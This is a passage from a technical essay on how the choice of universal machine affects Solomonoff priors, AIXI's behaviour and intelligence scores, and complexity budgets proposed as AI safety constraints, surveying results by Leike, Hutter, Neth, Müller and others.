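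*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026), by contrast, argues that if everyone agrees on one minimal machine, people can still add interpreters for their preferred languages, and the exact choice of machine matters little.

A predictor sees the next bit whatever it predicted, so each mistake gives it evidence for correcting itself, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. If two environments differ only in how they respond to actions the agent hasn't taken, their relative weights stay the same, and these weights may determine whether the agent ever tries those actions. The invariance theorem still limits how much changing the reference machine can alter the starting weights, but even a limited change can permanently alter the agent's behaviour. Leike and Hutter conclude that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI.

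*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of universal agents, includes an example in which a dogmatic prior keeps a Bayesian agent from exploring. A passive Bayesian learner, by contrast, can overcome any bias in a universal prior if it gets enough data.

### Intelligence scores that depend on the machine

In 2007 Legg and Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by how well it does across all environments, with simpler ones counting for more. The score of a policy p is the sum, over every environment ν, of the weight w(ν) times p's value in ν. This sum is p's value in the universal mixture ξ, so AIXI gets the highest possible score by definition, provided the test and the agent use the same reference machine.

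*From AGI to ASI* (2026) still presents this as the precise sense in which AIXI is optimal, and calls the universal prior "not an arbitrary choice". The optimality claim is correct, since no agent can expect more reward under a given prior than the agent that maximises reward under that prior. But Leike and Hutter's corollaries show how little it guarantees once the prior can vary:

- An AIXI built on one machine can score within any margin of the minimum when the test uses another. To build it, take a computable policy with a score close to the minimum, such as a long table of the worst possible moves, and make that policy AIXI's dogma.
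- A rigged test can give an ordinary AIXI a terrible score. Create an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. If the test gives this environment 99.9 percent of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and any policy that starts differently scores at least 0.999.
- Any computable policy scores within any margin of the maximum on some machine. This includes the policy of doing nothing.

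We can therefore learn little about an agent from a high score unless we have an independent reason to trust the reference machine used in the test. Safety arguments that assume a highly intelligent agent would behave like AIXI have the same problem, because AIXI can behave in almost any way depending on the reference machine.

Another standard result in AIXI's favour is that it is Pareto optimal on every machine, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. However, Leike and Hutter proved that every policy has this property.

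To see why, suppose that another policy dominates a policy p. At some point the two policies see the same history and choose different actions. There is an environment that reproduces this history, then gives full reward forever if the agent takes p's action and nothing otherwise. In that environment p does better than the other policy, so the other policy doesn't dominate p. The environment is computable even if p is not, because its program only has to contain one finite history and one action.

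### Where the dogma loses its hold

Dogmatic priors influence an agent by making it expect future losses, so they don't affect an agent that cares only about its next reward. With a horizon of one step, AIXI succeeds at predicting sequences whatever the reference machine. But such an agent is of limited use because it cannot accept a small loss now for a benefit later.

Leike and Hutter also make an exception for ergodic Markov decision processes, provided the agent's effective horizon grows without limit. The effective horizon is the number of future steps that carry nearly all the weight in the agent's total reward. In a Markov decision process, the latest observation contains everything relevant to what happens next. The process is ergodic if the agent eventually gets from any state to any other whatever policy it follows, so no mistake is permanent. Hutter proved that a Bayesian agent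 whose prior contains only such processes will eventually act optimally if its horizon grows in this way. Exploring the whole process takes a fixed number of steps, which are a shrinking part of the growing horizon, so the agent eventually gives up almost none of its total reward by exploring.

This condition fails for the most common kind of discounting. If each step counts one percent less than the one before, the next 459 steps carry at least 99 percent of the weight, however old the agent is. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* points out that a dogmatic prior can then trap the agent even in an ergodic process. The assumption that no mistake is permanent is also wrong for safety, which is largely about mistakes nobody can undo.

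### Exploration removes the bias but can destroy the agent

AIXI explores too little even when nobody has tampered with its reference machine. Laurent Orseau proved that for every universal machine there is a computable environment in which AIXI falls permanently short of the best achievable value. At some point AIXI decides that its current strategy is good enough and stops checking the alternatives, so it never discovers if one of them later becomes much better.

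The obvious remedy is to make the agent explore more than its expected reward justifies. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp follows AIXI's policy most of the time, but it explores for a full effective horizon whenever it expects to learn more from doing so than a threshold amount, which gradually falls towards zero. If the horizon doesn't grow too fast, BayesExp's average shortfall from the optimum goes to zero in every computable environment, whichever universal machine defines its prior.

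Thompson sampling, an older method, picks an environment at random according to the agent's current beliefs, acts for an effective horizon as if that environment were the true one, and then picks again. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) proves that the method's expected shortfall also goes to zero.

On the ten-bit dogmatic machine, each draw has about one chance in 1,024 of selecting an environment without the threat, so it would take about a thousand draws to get one. The agent may then depart from p and discover that the threat was empty. The guarantee holds on every machine, but the number of draws needed roughly doubles with every extra bit, reaching about a trillion for a 40-bit dogma.

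Later agents have stronger guarantees. Leike and Hutter listed strong asymptotic optimality as impossible. An agent with this property has a shortfall that itself goes to zero with probability 1. The impossibility proof covers only deterministic policies, as Leike's thesis makes clear. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents Inq, a bounded-horizon agent that explores at random and is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more. Inq achieves strong asymptotic optimality in every computable environment.

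In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) proved a slightly weaker result for an agent that predicts its future reward directly, without modelling the environment, and takes random actions at a fixed rate. The agent's shortfall eventually stays below any chosen margin if its parameters suit that margin and its prior gives some weight to the correct predictor. No deterministic policy, including AIXI's, can guarantee this for margins below 1/4.

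These guarantees compare the agent's value with the best it could still achieve from its current position. An agent that has fallen into an inescapable trap therefore meets them, because every action is now equally bad. Suppose an agent with two actions acts at random one percent of the time, and one of the actions leads straight into a trap. Even if the agent otherwise always avoids that action, it has a better than 99 percent chance of being in the trap within 1,000 steps. Leike and Hutter note that BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that it already expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

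In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) assume that no course of action brings almost perfect rewards forever. They prove that, for any given event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will then with probability 1 either cause the event or lose the ability to cause it. This is because the agent must keep trying everything, since it can never rule out that something better has become available. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated. They propose instead an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor and aims only to do at least as well as the mentor.

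The dogmatic prior shows why this trade-off is hard to avoid. As long as the agent follows p, its experience is the same whether the threat is empty or real. Without another source of information, such as a mentor, it can discover that the threat is empty only by doing something that would be disastrous if the threat were real. Designers therefore have to accept that risk if they want the choice of machine to stop mattering, or else rely on the prior.

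### Universal agents since 2024

Recent work has extended the theory of universal agents without removing their dependence on the machine. Young proved that, for sequence prediction, any average over all machines is itself the universal prior of some machine, and that every universal prior can be written as such an average. Averaging therefore doesn't avoid the choice of machine, because setting the weights amounts to choosing one. The dogmatic prior is itself an average of an ordinary universal mixture and D.

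*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a version of AIXI that predicts its own actions as well as its percepts, so that it can reason about other agents that are reasoning about it. If the agents' priors give some weight to the truth, their behaviour settles into a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is close to the best response to its own beliefs. That guarantee alone doesn't rule out a dogmatic prior, because AIXI with such a prior is already giving the best response to its own beliefs, and its experience never corrects them.

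*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to goals other than reward. According to the paper, objective guarantees of optimality or convergence are hard to prove for agents meant to succeed in such a wide range of environments, because the usual simplifying assumptions are not available.

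## Does more data make the choice of machine irrelevant?

The usual defence of universal priors is that the reference machine affects only where a predictor starts. Two predictors with different machines may give different predictions at first, but as they receive more of the same data, the evidence outweighs their priors and their predictions converge. *Realism about the external world* (2026) reports that theorists treat the choice of machine as "largely insignificant", because the theorems they prove hold for every universal machine. The defence rests on two correct mathematical results, but these concern long-run behaviour and a predictor that nobody can compute, which limits their use for safety.

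### Solomonoff's error bound

Suppose a computable process μ, which may involve chance, produces a sequence of bits. At each step a universal predictor M gives a probability that the next bit is 1, and μ determines the true probability. Take the difference between the two, square it, and add up the squares over all future steps. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the expected total is finite. Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives the bound as

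expected total squared error < ½ × ln 2 × K_U(μ), or about 0.347 × K_U(μ).

The proof has three steps:

- M is a weighted average that includes μ with weight 2^(−K_U(μ)). M therefore gives every string at least that fraction of the probability that μ gives it, and the logarithm of the ratio between them never exceeds K_U(μ) bits, or 0.693 × K_U(μ) nats.
- The expected logarithm of this ratio over the whole sequence equals the sum of the KL divergences at the individual steps.
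- At each step, the squared error is at most half the KL divergence in nats.

Moving to a machine V raises K(μ) by at most c(V,U). If c(V,U) is 500 bits, the bound rises by at most 0.347 × 500, or about 173, however long the sequence is. Being almost certain of the wrong bit adds about 1 to the total error, and giving a probability of one half to a bit that is certain to come next adds 0.25. The increase therefore allows about 173 more confident mistakes or 690 more steps of pure guessing, which is negligible over a billion steps.

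When a process is noisy, even an informed predictor, one that uses μ itself, keeps making errors. Hutter's bound on M's additional errors grows with the number of these errors, but more slowly. If μ has a complexity of 500 bits and the informed predictor makes 10,000 errors, M may make up to about 3,000 more. If the informed predictor makes 10 million, M may make up to about 84,000 more. The bound falls from 30 percent of the informed predictor's errors to less than 1 percent.

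### Priors that agree on what is impossible

The second result compares two priors. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved it in 1962, and *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) applies it to universal priors. Suppose that every event with a positive probability under a prior p also has a positive probability under a prior q. Then, with probability 1 according to p, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event, including events that depend on the entire infinite future, shrinks to zero as both priors are updated on more bits. Statisticians call this merging of opinions.

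A small example shows why the condition matters. Three people consider only two hypotheses, that every bit will be 0 or that the bits come from a fair coin. They then see a run of zeros.

| Prior weight on "always 0" | Probability of another 0 after 10 zeros | After 20 zeros |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 99.95 percent | 99.99995 percent |
| 1 percent | 95.6 percent | 99.995 percent |
| Zero | 50 percent | 50 percent |

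The first two people soon agree, but the third never does. Each 0 doubles the odds in favour of "always 0", but the third person's odds started at zero and stay at zero when doubled.

Universal priors meet the condition because each one contains every other with some positive weight. Their predictions therefore merge with probability 1, but how long this takes depends on the weights. If a machine gives "always 0" a weight of 2^(−500) and the fair coin nearly all the rest, the two hypotheses become equally probable only after about 500 zeros.

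Convergence "with probability 1" also allows exceptions. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, notes that for any two universal predictors there are sequences on which their predictions never converge to each other. Saarinen (2025), in *Limits of Solomonoff Induction*, extends earlier proofs that a universal predictor can fail to converge to the true probabilities on some random sequences. These sequences have a combined probability of zero, and Neth points out that Bayesian convergence theorems generally have such exceptions.

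### Putting existing knowledge before the new data

Rathmanner and Hutter concede that the machine matters when the data sequence is short. Like *Universal Learning Theory*, they recommend giving the predictor existing knowledge, either as an extra input or as a prefix to the new sequence. Designers can use the extra input for a theory they already trust and the prefix for past observations. Rathmanner and Hutter regard the two methods as nearly equivalent, and suggest that the added material could, at the extreme, contain all scientific knowledge.

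Earlier data can greatly reduce the bound on future error. After a history x of n bits, the expected future error is at most about (K(μ|x) + K(n)) × ln 2, plus a constant. (This bound uses a slightly different measure of error, so it lacks the factor of ½.) Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of a process that repeatedly shows the same picture, which has a complexity of a million bits. At the start, the bound on total error is about 693,000. After the picture has appeared once, the bound falls to a small constant, because the predictor only has to copy the picture from then on.

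Prefixing knowledge does not remove the compiler constant from the bound, since K(μ|x) also depends on the machine. It helps to the extent that the knowledge makes the machines easier to translate into each other or leaves less to predict. Young also points out that joining many separate records into one long string can add information that was in none of them, for example if someone has sorted the records. The predictor may then settle on a program more complicated than the process that produced the data.

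### Grue, and which choice comes first

In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are either green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. Every emerald observed so far has been both green and grue. If all emeralds are green, the next one will be green, but if all emeralds are grue, it will be blue.

Whether "green" is simpler than "grue" depends on the language. In a language with basic words for "grue" and its mirror image, "bleen", "green" needs the longer definition "grue if already observed, bleen if not". Neth makes the same point with programs. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones, but on a "gruesome" machine, which has the switch built in, the second program is shorter. After ten zeros, predictors based on the two machines can favour opposite bits.

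*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* gives a numerical example. A function f on the integers 0 to 18 returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. The natural guess is f(x) = x, which gives 0 for 0. But x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), taking the remainder after division by 19, fits the same three observations and gives 9 for 0. Nothing in the data favours the first formula, so the preference for it has to come from the language used to measure simplicity.

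More data eventually refutes any particular gruesome hypothesis that is false. However, someone who knows that there will be n bits of data can build a machine whose bias those bits won't reduce. Let S be the hypothesis that the sequence behaves as M predicts for the first n bits and then continues with a chosen string z. A machine with a ten-bit prefix, like the dogmatic machines above, can give S a weight of 1,023/1,024 and leave the rest to M. S and M assign the same probability to any first n bits, so the odds in favour of S are still 1,023 to 1 after those bits are seen. The predictor then gives z a probability of more than 99.9 percent.

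This works even if n is a trillion, because the machine needs only a short description of n and none of the data. If z doesn't appear, S loses all its weight and the predictor recovers, but it has already assigned high probability to a wrong prediction at the point the builder chose.

This doesn't conflict with the merging theorem, because the choices are made in a different order. As Sterkenburg explains, the average complexities per bit of two fixed machines converge as the sequence grows. But if the machines are chosen after the sequence is fixed, the ratio between the probabilities they give it can be anything. Designers who rely on a long record therefore have to commit to a machine without tailoring it to the record's length. Even then, they can't determine from the theorem whether the record is long enough for that machine.

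Some defenders recommend using other priors when the history is short. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* suggests that the shorter the history, the more people should trust the priors that evolution gave them.

### When the errors come, and how bad they are

A limit on the total error does not determine when the errors happen. Suppose μ has a complexity of 1,000 bits on V, so the total squared error is at most about 347. Each prediction that is off by more than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to this total, so the expected number of such predictions is less than 34,700. They might all come at the beginning, or the first might come after ten million good predictions. Rathmanner and Hutter accept that an environment can be simple for a long time and then change suddenly. So no fixed period of testing can guarantee that the large errors are over.

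The choice of machine also affects when M's prediction errors are largest. For a computable sequence, the probability that M assigns to the wrong bit at step n is roughly proportional to 2^(−K(n)). M therefore assigns a higher probability to a 0 after a million ones than after 982,093 ones, because a million has a shorter description. Both probabilities are tiny on an ordinary machine, and Rathmanner and Hutter note that the bound on total error keeps such peaks small and infrequent. But on a machine with 982,093 built in, the peak at that point would be larger.

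Designers could get some protection by choosing the time of an important decision at random. If they pick one step out of 100 million, the chance of landing on one of the 34,700 large errors is less than 0.04 percent. This works only if the important prediction is part of the same stream as the others. If opening a valve for the first time changes how the plant behaves, predicting the result is not part of that stream, because the earlier predictions were about a plant with the valve closed.

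The bounds also treat all errors of the same size alike, so misjudging whether an email is spam counts as much as misjudging whether a valve will release toxic gas. Yet a few hundred mistakes are acceptable in a spam filter, while a single mistake about the valve could be too many. When the predictor's forecasts guide an agent's actions, the predictor may never correct its mistakes, as with the dogmatic priors.

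### Neth's dilemma

The defence so far assumes a predictor that uses the universal prior exactly, which no physical system can do because the prior is uncomputable. Defenders of the prior usually reply that a computable approximation is good enough. For example, one could search for short programs for a limited time and use the best ones found. Solomonoff called the ideal a "gold standard" for practical methods.

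Neth argues that this reply undermines the appeal to convergence. His argument relies on a 1963 theorem by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, which implies that every computable prior gives probability zero to some computable sequence.

The proof builds a sequence from any computable prior p. The first bit is 0. Each later bit is 1 if p gives a 1 a probability below one half at that step, and 0 otherwise. The sequence is computable because p is. Under p, each later bit has a probability of at most one half, so it at least halves the probability of the sequence so far. The probability of the whole infinite sequence is therefore zero.

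Laplace's rule of succession, for example, sets the probability of a 1 at (ones so far + 1) / (bits so far + 2). Suppose each bit is the one to which the rule gives the lower probability, with ties going to 0. After the initial 0, the rule gives 1/3, so the next bit is 1. It then gives 1/2, so the next bit is 0, then 2/5, so the next is 1. The result is 010101 repeating forever, an obvious pattern that Laplace's rule never learns. A more sophisticated predictor would learn this pattern, but the same procedure produces another sequence that it predicts badly.

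Two computable approximations, p and q, each assign probability zero to at least one computable sequence, but q may assign positive probability to a sequence that has probability zero under p. The merging theorem then no longer guarantees that the two priors will converge.

Neth's example is the fair-coin prior, which gives the infinite sequence of all zeros probability zero. Other computable priors can give that sequence a positive probability, as those of the first two people in the table do.

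More data can even increase disagreement. Neth cites a 2018 theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart. If p gives a positive probability to an event to which q gives probability zero, then p also gives a positive probability to polarisation, in which shared evidence drives the two priors towards the greatest possible disagreement. In the table, the first person gives a 50 percent chance to an endless run of zeros. If every bit is 0, that person becomes ever more certain that all the remaining bits will be 0, while the third person continues to give this a probability of zero.

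The two approximations might come from different universal machines, or from different shortcuts applied to the same machine. Defenders of universal priors must therefore either keep guaranteed convergence and accept that no person or AI system can use the prior, or use an approximation and find another argument for the machine and shortcut they picked.

### How strong is the dilemma?

Neth accepts that allowing only approximations that agree on what is impossible would restore convergence. But these approximations would then all rule out some of the same computable sequences in advance, and the universal prior was meant to avoid such assumptions.

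An anonymous referee suggested that an agent's real prior might be the uncomputable one, and that the approximations are only tools for calculating it. Neth grants that this would solve the problem if an agent could have such a prior. He doubts that one can, because physical agents seem able to represent and act on only computable priors.

Sterkenburg likewise notes that finite approximations need not converge, and adds that although an approximation to M's predictions improves in the limit, there is no general way to tell how close it is at any given time. The user therefore has to decide when to stop calculating. If a program makes that decision, the resulting predictor is computable and Putnam's theorem applies to it. Sterkenburg also notes that any computable prediction method counts as an approximation to universal prediction on some machine, with suitable limits on the calculation.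 Knowing that a deployed system "approximates Solomonoff induction" therefore gives no information about its predictions unless one also knows the machine and the limits.

The closest thing to a published reply seems to be *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, which lists Neth among the critics of universal induction. It measures how accessible a hypothesis is from an "information vantage point" (all the information someone already has) instead of searching for absolute simplicity. For example, "Text of Hamlet" is a sufficient description of the play for a reader who knows where to find it. The paper proves that a rival method can outpredict universal induction from this vantage point only to the extent that the rival's code already contains information about the data.

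That is a good answer to the complaint that universal priors ignore what people know. But the theorem's optimal predictor is uncomputable, as the paper acknowledges, so the result doesn't guarantee that two practical approximations will agree. The paper relies instead on evidence that frontier AI systems roughly approximate the ideal. Young's method of learning from a whole dataset, which weights all universal machines and updates the weights on the data, is uncomputable for the same reason.

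Neth shows that convergence is not guaranteed, but good approximations could still agree on nearly all the data they encounter in practice. The sequence that defeats a powerful predictor also takes a lot of computation to produce, because each bit requires running the predictor. Such a sequence is unlikely to arise in nature by chance, but an opponent with access to the predictor could easily produce one by checking each forecast and then doing the opposite.

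### When a safety constraint can use this defence

The defence works best for a computable system with an agreed list of hypotheses. Sterkenburg gives the relevant theorem for a predictor that averages over a pool of other predictors. The predictor's total logarithmic loss on any sequence exceeds that of any pool member by at most −log2 of that member's starting weight.

Suppose a bank monitors payments for fraud with a pool of a million models. If the models start with equal weights, the monitor's total loss is at most 20 bits more than the best model's, however many payments it checks. If the best model instead starts with a weight of one in a billion, the limit is 30 bits. This difference in priors hardly matters if the bank soon learns which payments were fraudulent and can reverse its mistakes. But if no model in the pool can recognise a new kind of fraud, the theorem doesn't guarantee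 that the monitor will learn to detect it.

More data is a much weaker defence for a system that must be right the first time, such as one that decides whether to release an engineered organism. Designers can train it on a large record first, but they can't tell from the theorems whether it has already made its last serious error. They need a separate reason to trust its prior on the question it must decide.

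This defence doesn't apply to a complexity budget, because the rule K_U(p|t) ≤ b compares the length of one program with a fixed number and doesn't use later observations. If changing the machine reduces a dangerous policy's complexity from 600 bits to 100, the policy fits within a 500-bit budget, and more data won't change that.

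## Attempts to single out a natural machine

More data doesn't make a complexity budget less dependent on the reference machine, so the budget's designers have to defend their choice of machine directly. That would be easy if one universal machine were the natural one for measuring program lengths, or if there were a fair way to average over all universal machines. Müller has made the most thorough search for such an average.

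### A random walk among machines

Müller's work, first posted in 2006, started from the fact that the machine with a million random bits built in can easily imitate an ordinary machine, while the reverse is hard. If unnatural machines are generally hard to imitate, one could measure how natural a machine is by how often it turns up when machines imitate one another at random.

After a universal machine reads one bit, it treats the rest of its input as some machine, possibly a different one, would treat it from the start. For at least one of the two possible bits, the resulting machine is also universal. Müller's random walk moves from machine to machine in this way. A coin toss picks the bit if both lead to universal machines. Otherwise, the walk takes the only bit that does.

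Suppose the walk is at the machine with the million bits built in. The input 0 makes that machine print its stored string and stop, so the walk can leave only on input 1, which leads to the ordinary machine. Getting back requires about a million coin tosses to come out in one particular sequence. The walk should therefore spend far more time at the ordinary machine.

If each machine's share of the steps settled to a fixed value, and the shares added up to 1, they would form a stationary distribution. Müller planned to average each string's coin-toss probability over all universal machines, weighted by these shares. The string's complexity would then be minus the base-2 logarithm of that average, and no one would have to choose a reference machine.

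### Two reasons the walk fails

Müller proved that no stationary distribution exists. One proof uses a machine M1 that reads its input in blocks of one bit, two bits, three bits and so on. If a block contains only zeros, M1 runs the rest of the input on an ordinary universal machine. Otherwise it moves on to the next block. Let M2 be the machine M1 becomes after moving on from the first block, M3 the machine it becomes after moving on from the second, and so on. Each of these machines is universal because it simulates the ordinary machine when given the right number of zeros.

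When the bits are random, the first block is all zeros half the time, the second a quarter of the time and the third an eighth of the time. The walk therefore moves from M1 to M2 with probability 1/2, from M2 to M3 with probability 3/4, and from M3 to M4 with probability 7/8. The chance of getting past the first four blocks is 30.8 percent, and the chance of getting past all of them is 28.9 percent. So a walk that reaches M1 has more than a one-in-four chance of never returning to it. In the long run, every machine's share of the steps approaches zero. Müller compares M1 to a computer virus because it mostly emulates slightly altered copies of itself.

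M1 and its successors are bad at imitating other machines; M20, for example, needs 20 zeros before it behaves like an ordinary machine. Müller's random walk gives less weight to machines that are hard to imitate, but not to machines that are bad at imitating others. Some natural changes to the step probabilities fix this particular problem.

His other proof is harder to get around. Let σ be a computable rule that relabels strings, for example by swapping 0s and 1s. Every machine C has a relabelled version σC, which prints σ(x) whenever C prints x. Relabelling affects only the output, so if C turns into D on reading some bit, σC turns into σD on reading the same bit. The network of machines around σC is an exact copy of the network around C, so a stationary distribution would have to give both machines the same probability. But C has infinitely many relabelled versions. If its probability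 were one in a trillion, any two trillion of those versions would have a combined probability of 2. The probability of C, and of every other machine, must therefore be zero.

A bizarrely relabelled machine need not be harder to imitate than the ordinary one. Take a string s of a million coin tosses, and let σ flip the bits of every string at the positions where s has a 1. On the relabelled machine, s has a very short program, the one that prints a million zeros on the ordinary machine, while a million zeros require a program of about a million bits. Each machine needs roughly a million bits to imitate the other.

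This argument rules out a stationary distribution under any transition rule that gives each available step a positive probability and treats relabelled machines alike, not just under coin tosses. Under any such rule, the walk also isn't certain to return to the machine where it started, which is a stronger result.

There are ways to weaken these assumptions, but none has yet produced a convincing measure:

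- **Restarting at a chosen machine.** If the walk jumps to a machine U with probability 1/2 at every step, a stationary distribution exists and U has at least half of it. This gives something like ordinary Kolmogorov complexity, with U chosen by hand.
- **Treating relabelled machines alike only on average.** A complicated relabelling should perhaps count for less than a simple one. One would then have to find the weights on relabellings and the step probabilities together, since each depends on the other. It is not clear how to do this in a canonical way.
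- **Accepting scores that add up to infinity.** Add up the bits that two machines need to imitate each other, and call the sum d. A machine's score is the total of 2^(−d) over all the machines it could be paired with. No score exceeds 3, and relabelling doesn't change a score. But a machine can come close to 3 merely by being good at imitating variants of itself.
- **Using only machines that print nothing.** Relabelling outputs has no effect on machines that only halt or run forever. But suppose that machines whose networks look alike for the first few steps must have similar probabilities. Infinitely many machines resemble any given one to that extent, so the total is again infinite. A measure without this requirement might still exist.

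### Restricted sets of machines

Müller did find infinite sets of machines on which the walk settles into a stationary distribution. One construction starts with a universal machine U and a short string such as 11, where U can simulate every machine using a prefix that doesn't contain 11. It then alters every machine so that whenever 11 appears in the input, the machine restarts as U. From any machine, two coin tosses that both give 1 take the walk to the altered version of U, which therefore has at least a quarter of the stationary distribution. With a ten-bit string in place of 11, its guaranteed share would be 1/1,024.

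Within such a set, the result doesn't depend on where the walk starts. Short compilers also keep the machines' probabilities close together. If two machines in the set can each simulate the other with a ten-bit compiler, neither can be more than 1,024 times as probable as the other. If the set also includes, for each machine, the version that prints the opposite bits, then 10111 and 01000 are equally probable, whereas a single machine might arbitrarily make one more probable than the other.

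The result still depends on the choice of U and of the reset string. Müller also proved that relabelling all the machines in a working set gives another working set, with the probabilities carried over to the relabelled strings, and the theory provides no reason to prefer the original set.

Müller interprets this physically, using the example of a box of gas. To measure the complexity of the gas's state, a physicist has to write the state as a string. One physicist may list the positions of the particles first, another the velocities. Converting between their formats is a relabelling, which can change the complexity. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the constant will run into this ambiguity and must fail.

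This conclusion is less damaging if everyone uses sensible formats. A short program can convert a list with positions first into one with velocities first, so switching between them changes complexities only slightly. The large changes come from relabellings that need long programs, such as the one based on s. But excluding those relabellings for being complicated requires a machine on which to measure their complexity.

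### Short compilers to and from an agreed machine

A less ambitious approach is to agree on a machine U and accept only machines close to it, as Rathmanner and Hutter suggest. Requiring short compilers in both directions excludes machines with a lot built in and machines that make every program much longer.

This limits the damage a bad machine can do, but it still leaves many machines to choose from, since each of the 2^301 − 1 prefixes of 300 bits or fewer could turn U into a different machine. A 300-bit allowance is also enough to build in a harmful policy with a 250-bit description.

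The agreement on U also needs a justification. Universal machines fall into infinitely many families whose members have short interpreters for one another but not for machines outside the family. Relabelling all the ordinary machines with the million-bit string s creates such a family. Someone who started with that family would find that the machines they knew all had short interpreters for one another, and would reject ours as rigged.

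Comparing the lengths of machines' descriptions on one another does not single out a natural machine either. One could start with any machine, find the universal machine with the shortest description on it, switch to that machine and repeat. But a builder can design a machine on which its own description is the shortest, and the procedure will never leave that machine after reaching it.

### Very small languages

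Another option is to pick a language so small that it has no room for hidden content. A well-known candidate is John Tromp's binary lambda calculus, which has only three constructs (variables, function definitions and function applications) and encodes them in bits. Tromp has published interpreters for the language, written in the language itself, that take little more than 200 bits. An interpreter that small can't contain a detailed plan for a fraud or a million random bits.

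But the 200 bits are measured in binary lambda calculus. A rigged machine with a one-bit instruction for running itself would look even smaller. The figure is reassuring only if one already accepts binary lambda calculus or finds that other plausible languages can also describe it briefly.

The lengths of short programs also differ between compact languages. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* gives the sizes of programs for Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule. The shortest known to Xu take 6, 32, 39 or 96 bytes, depending on the language. Six bytes is 48 bits and 96 bytes is 768 bits, so a 500-bit budget would admit the Game of Life in the first language and exclude it in the last. Nobody designed these languages to make the Game of Life look simple or complex for the sake of a safety constraint.

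Agreeing on a language wouldn't completely fix the prior either. A universal prior normally generates programs with a fair coin, but one could use a biased coin. *A Generalized Characterization of Algorithmic Probability* (Sterkenburg, 2017) proves that replacing the fair coin with any continuous computable measure yields the same class of priors, taken over all compatible universal machines. (A continuous measure gives each infinite sequence probability zero.) A biased coin on one machine therefore gives the same prior as a fair coin on another, so someone could change the prior by changing the coin, without changing the machine.

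### Averaging over small Turing machines

An alternative to picking one machine is to run every small Turing machine in some standard format and count how often each string appears. *A Computable Measure of Algorithmic Probability by Finite Approximations* (Soler-Toscano and Zenil, 2015) does this with machines that have two symbols, one tape and n internal states. There are (4n + 2)^(2n) such machines, which is 36 for one state, 10,000 for two and about 27 trillion for five.

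Coin tosses determine the machine, starting with its number of states, which is n with probability 2^(−n). One more toss sets the blank tape to all zeros or all ones, and the remaining tosses select a machine from the list of those with n states. Describing a machine this way takes 17 bits if it has two states and 51 if it has five. A string's probability is the chance that the selected machine prints it and halts. Stopping at five states changes the probabilities of all strings by a total of at most 1/32.

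This measure is computable, unlike a universal prior. Every cell that the machine visits counts as part of its output, so a machine that prints a ten-bit string can use only ten cells. With five states, it has at most 51,200 possible configurations. If it runs for more than 51,200 steps without halting, it has repeated a configuration and will loop forever, so the program can stop simulating it.

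Averaging over many machines limits the influence of any one machine's quirks, and it suits short strings, for which the compiler constant matters most. But the method gives up universality, as Soler-Toscano and Zenil acknowledge. A machine's output includes whatever it wrote in working memory, so a short string that takes a lot of memory to compute can look far more complex than it is. The invariance theorem doesn't apply, and the method can overstate a string's complexity by any amount.

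The counts also depend on the choice of format, and would change if the machines had three symbols or two tapes, or if large machines got more weight. Averaging over formats would require weights for the formats, just as Young's averages over universal machines require weights for the machines.

### A machine modelled on the human brain

The candidates so far are meant to be neutral. For a safety constraint, one might instead prefer a machine that gives short descriptions to the things people find simple. On a machine that worked like a human brain, "green" would be simpler than "grue", and a rule about emails would not first have to define an email in terms of marks on a tape. People could also predict more easily which policies a budget would allow.

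Such a machine would look very unnatural by Müller's standard. A person with pencil and paper can follow the rules of a Turing machine after a short explanation, but a Turing machine needs a description of the brain to imitate a person. The human genome has about three billion letters, or six billion bits uncompressed, and it leaves out everything a person learns. Designers would also have to decide whose brain to use, at what age and with what education.

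More importantly, ideas that come easily to people include harmful ones. "Do what a clever thief would do" would be a short program on this machine. The brain model makes it easier to describe how to deceive and exploit people as well as what they value. A budget based on it would still need another way to distinguish plans that serve people's values from plans that exploit them.

### What random strings can compute

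The machine can also affect what someone could do with knowledge of complexity. Imagine a device that instantly reports whether a string is random, in the sense that no program shorter than the string prints it. Earlier work showed that on some universal machines, a fast algorithm with access to this device could solve the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops. ("Fast" here means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.)

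Milovanov (2026), in *Limit on the computational power of C-random strings*, constructs a universal machine on which no fast algorithm can do this. The result concerns plain complexity, which doesn't require programs to be prefix-free. It holds even if the device answers the more detailed question of whether a string's complexity is at most k.

In the proof, any fast algorithm that could solve the halting problem with the device could also use binary search to quickly count the strings with complexity at most m. Milovanov's machine makes every fast algorithm get this count wrong for some m. It runs ordinary programs when they follow a fixed number of zeros. On inputs that begin with a 1, it runs a function designed to make the algorithms' counts wrong by giving selected strings short programs.

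Ordinary programs become longer by only a constant, so the invariance theorem applies as usual. Yet a question about the whole set of random strings has opposite answers on different machines. The difference is only in speed, because Martin Kummer showed that a slower algorithm can solve the halting problem on every universal machine, using a device that recognizes random strings.

One way to avoid choosing a machine is to keep only the results that hold on all of them. For prefix-free complexity, mathematicians have shown that any problem a fast algorithm can solve with the device on every universal machine can also be solved without it, given exponentially large memory. For plain complexity, it is still unknown whether any problem that no ordinary algorithm can solve becomes quickly solvable with the device on every machine.

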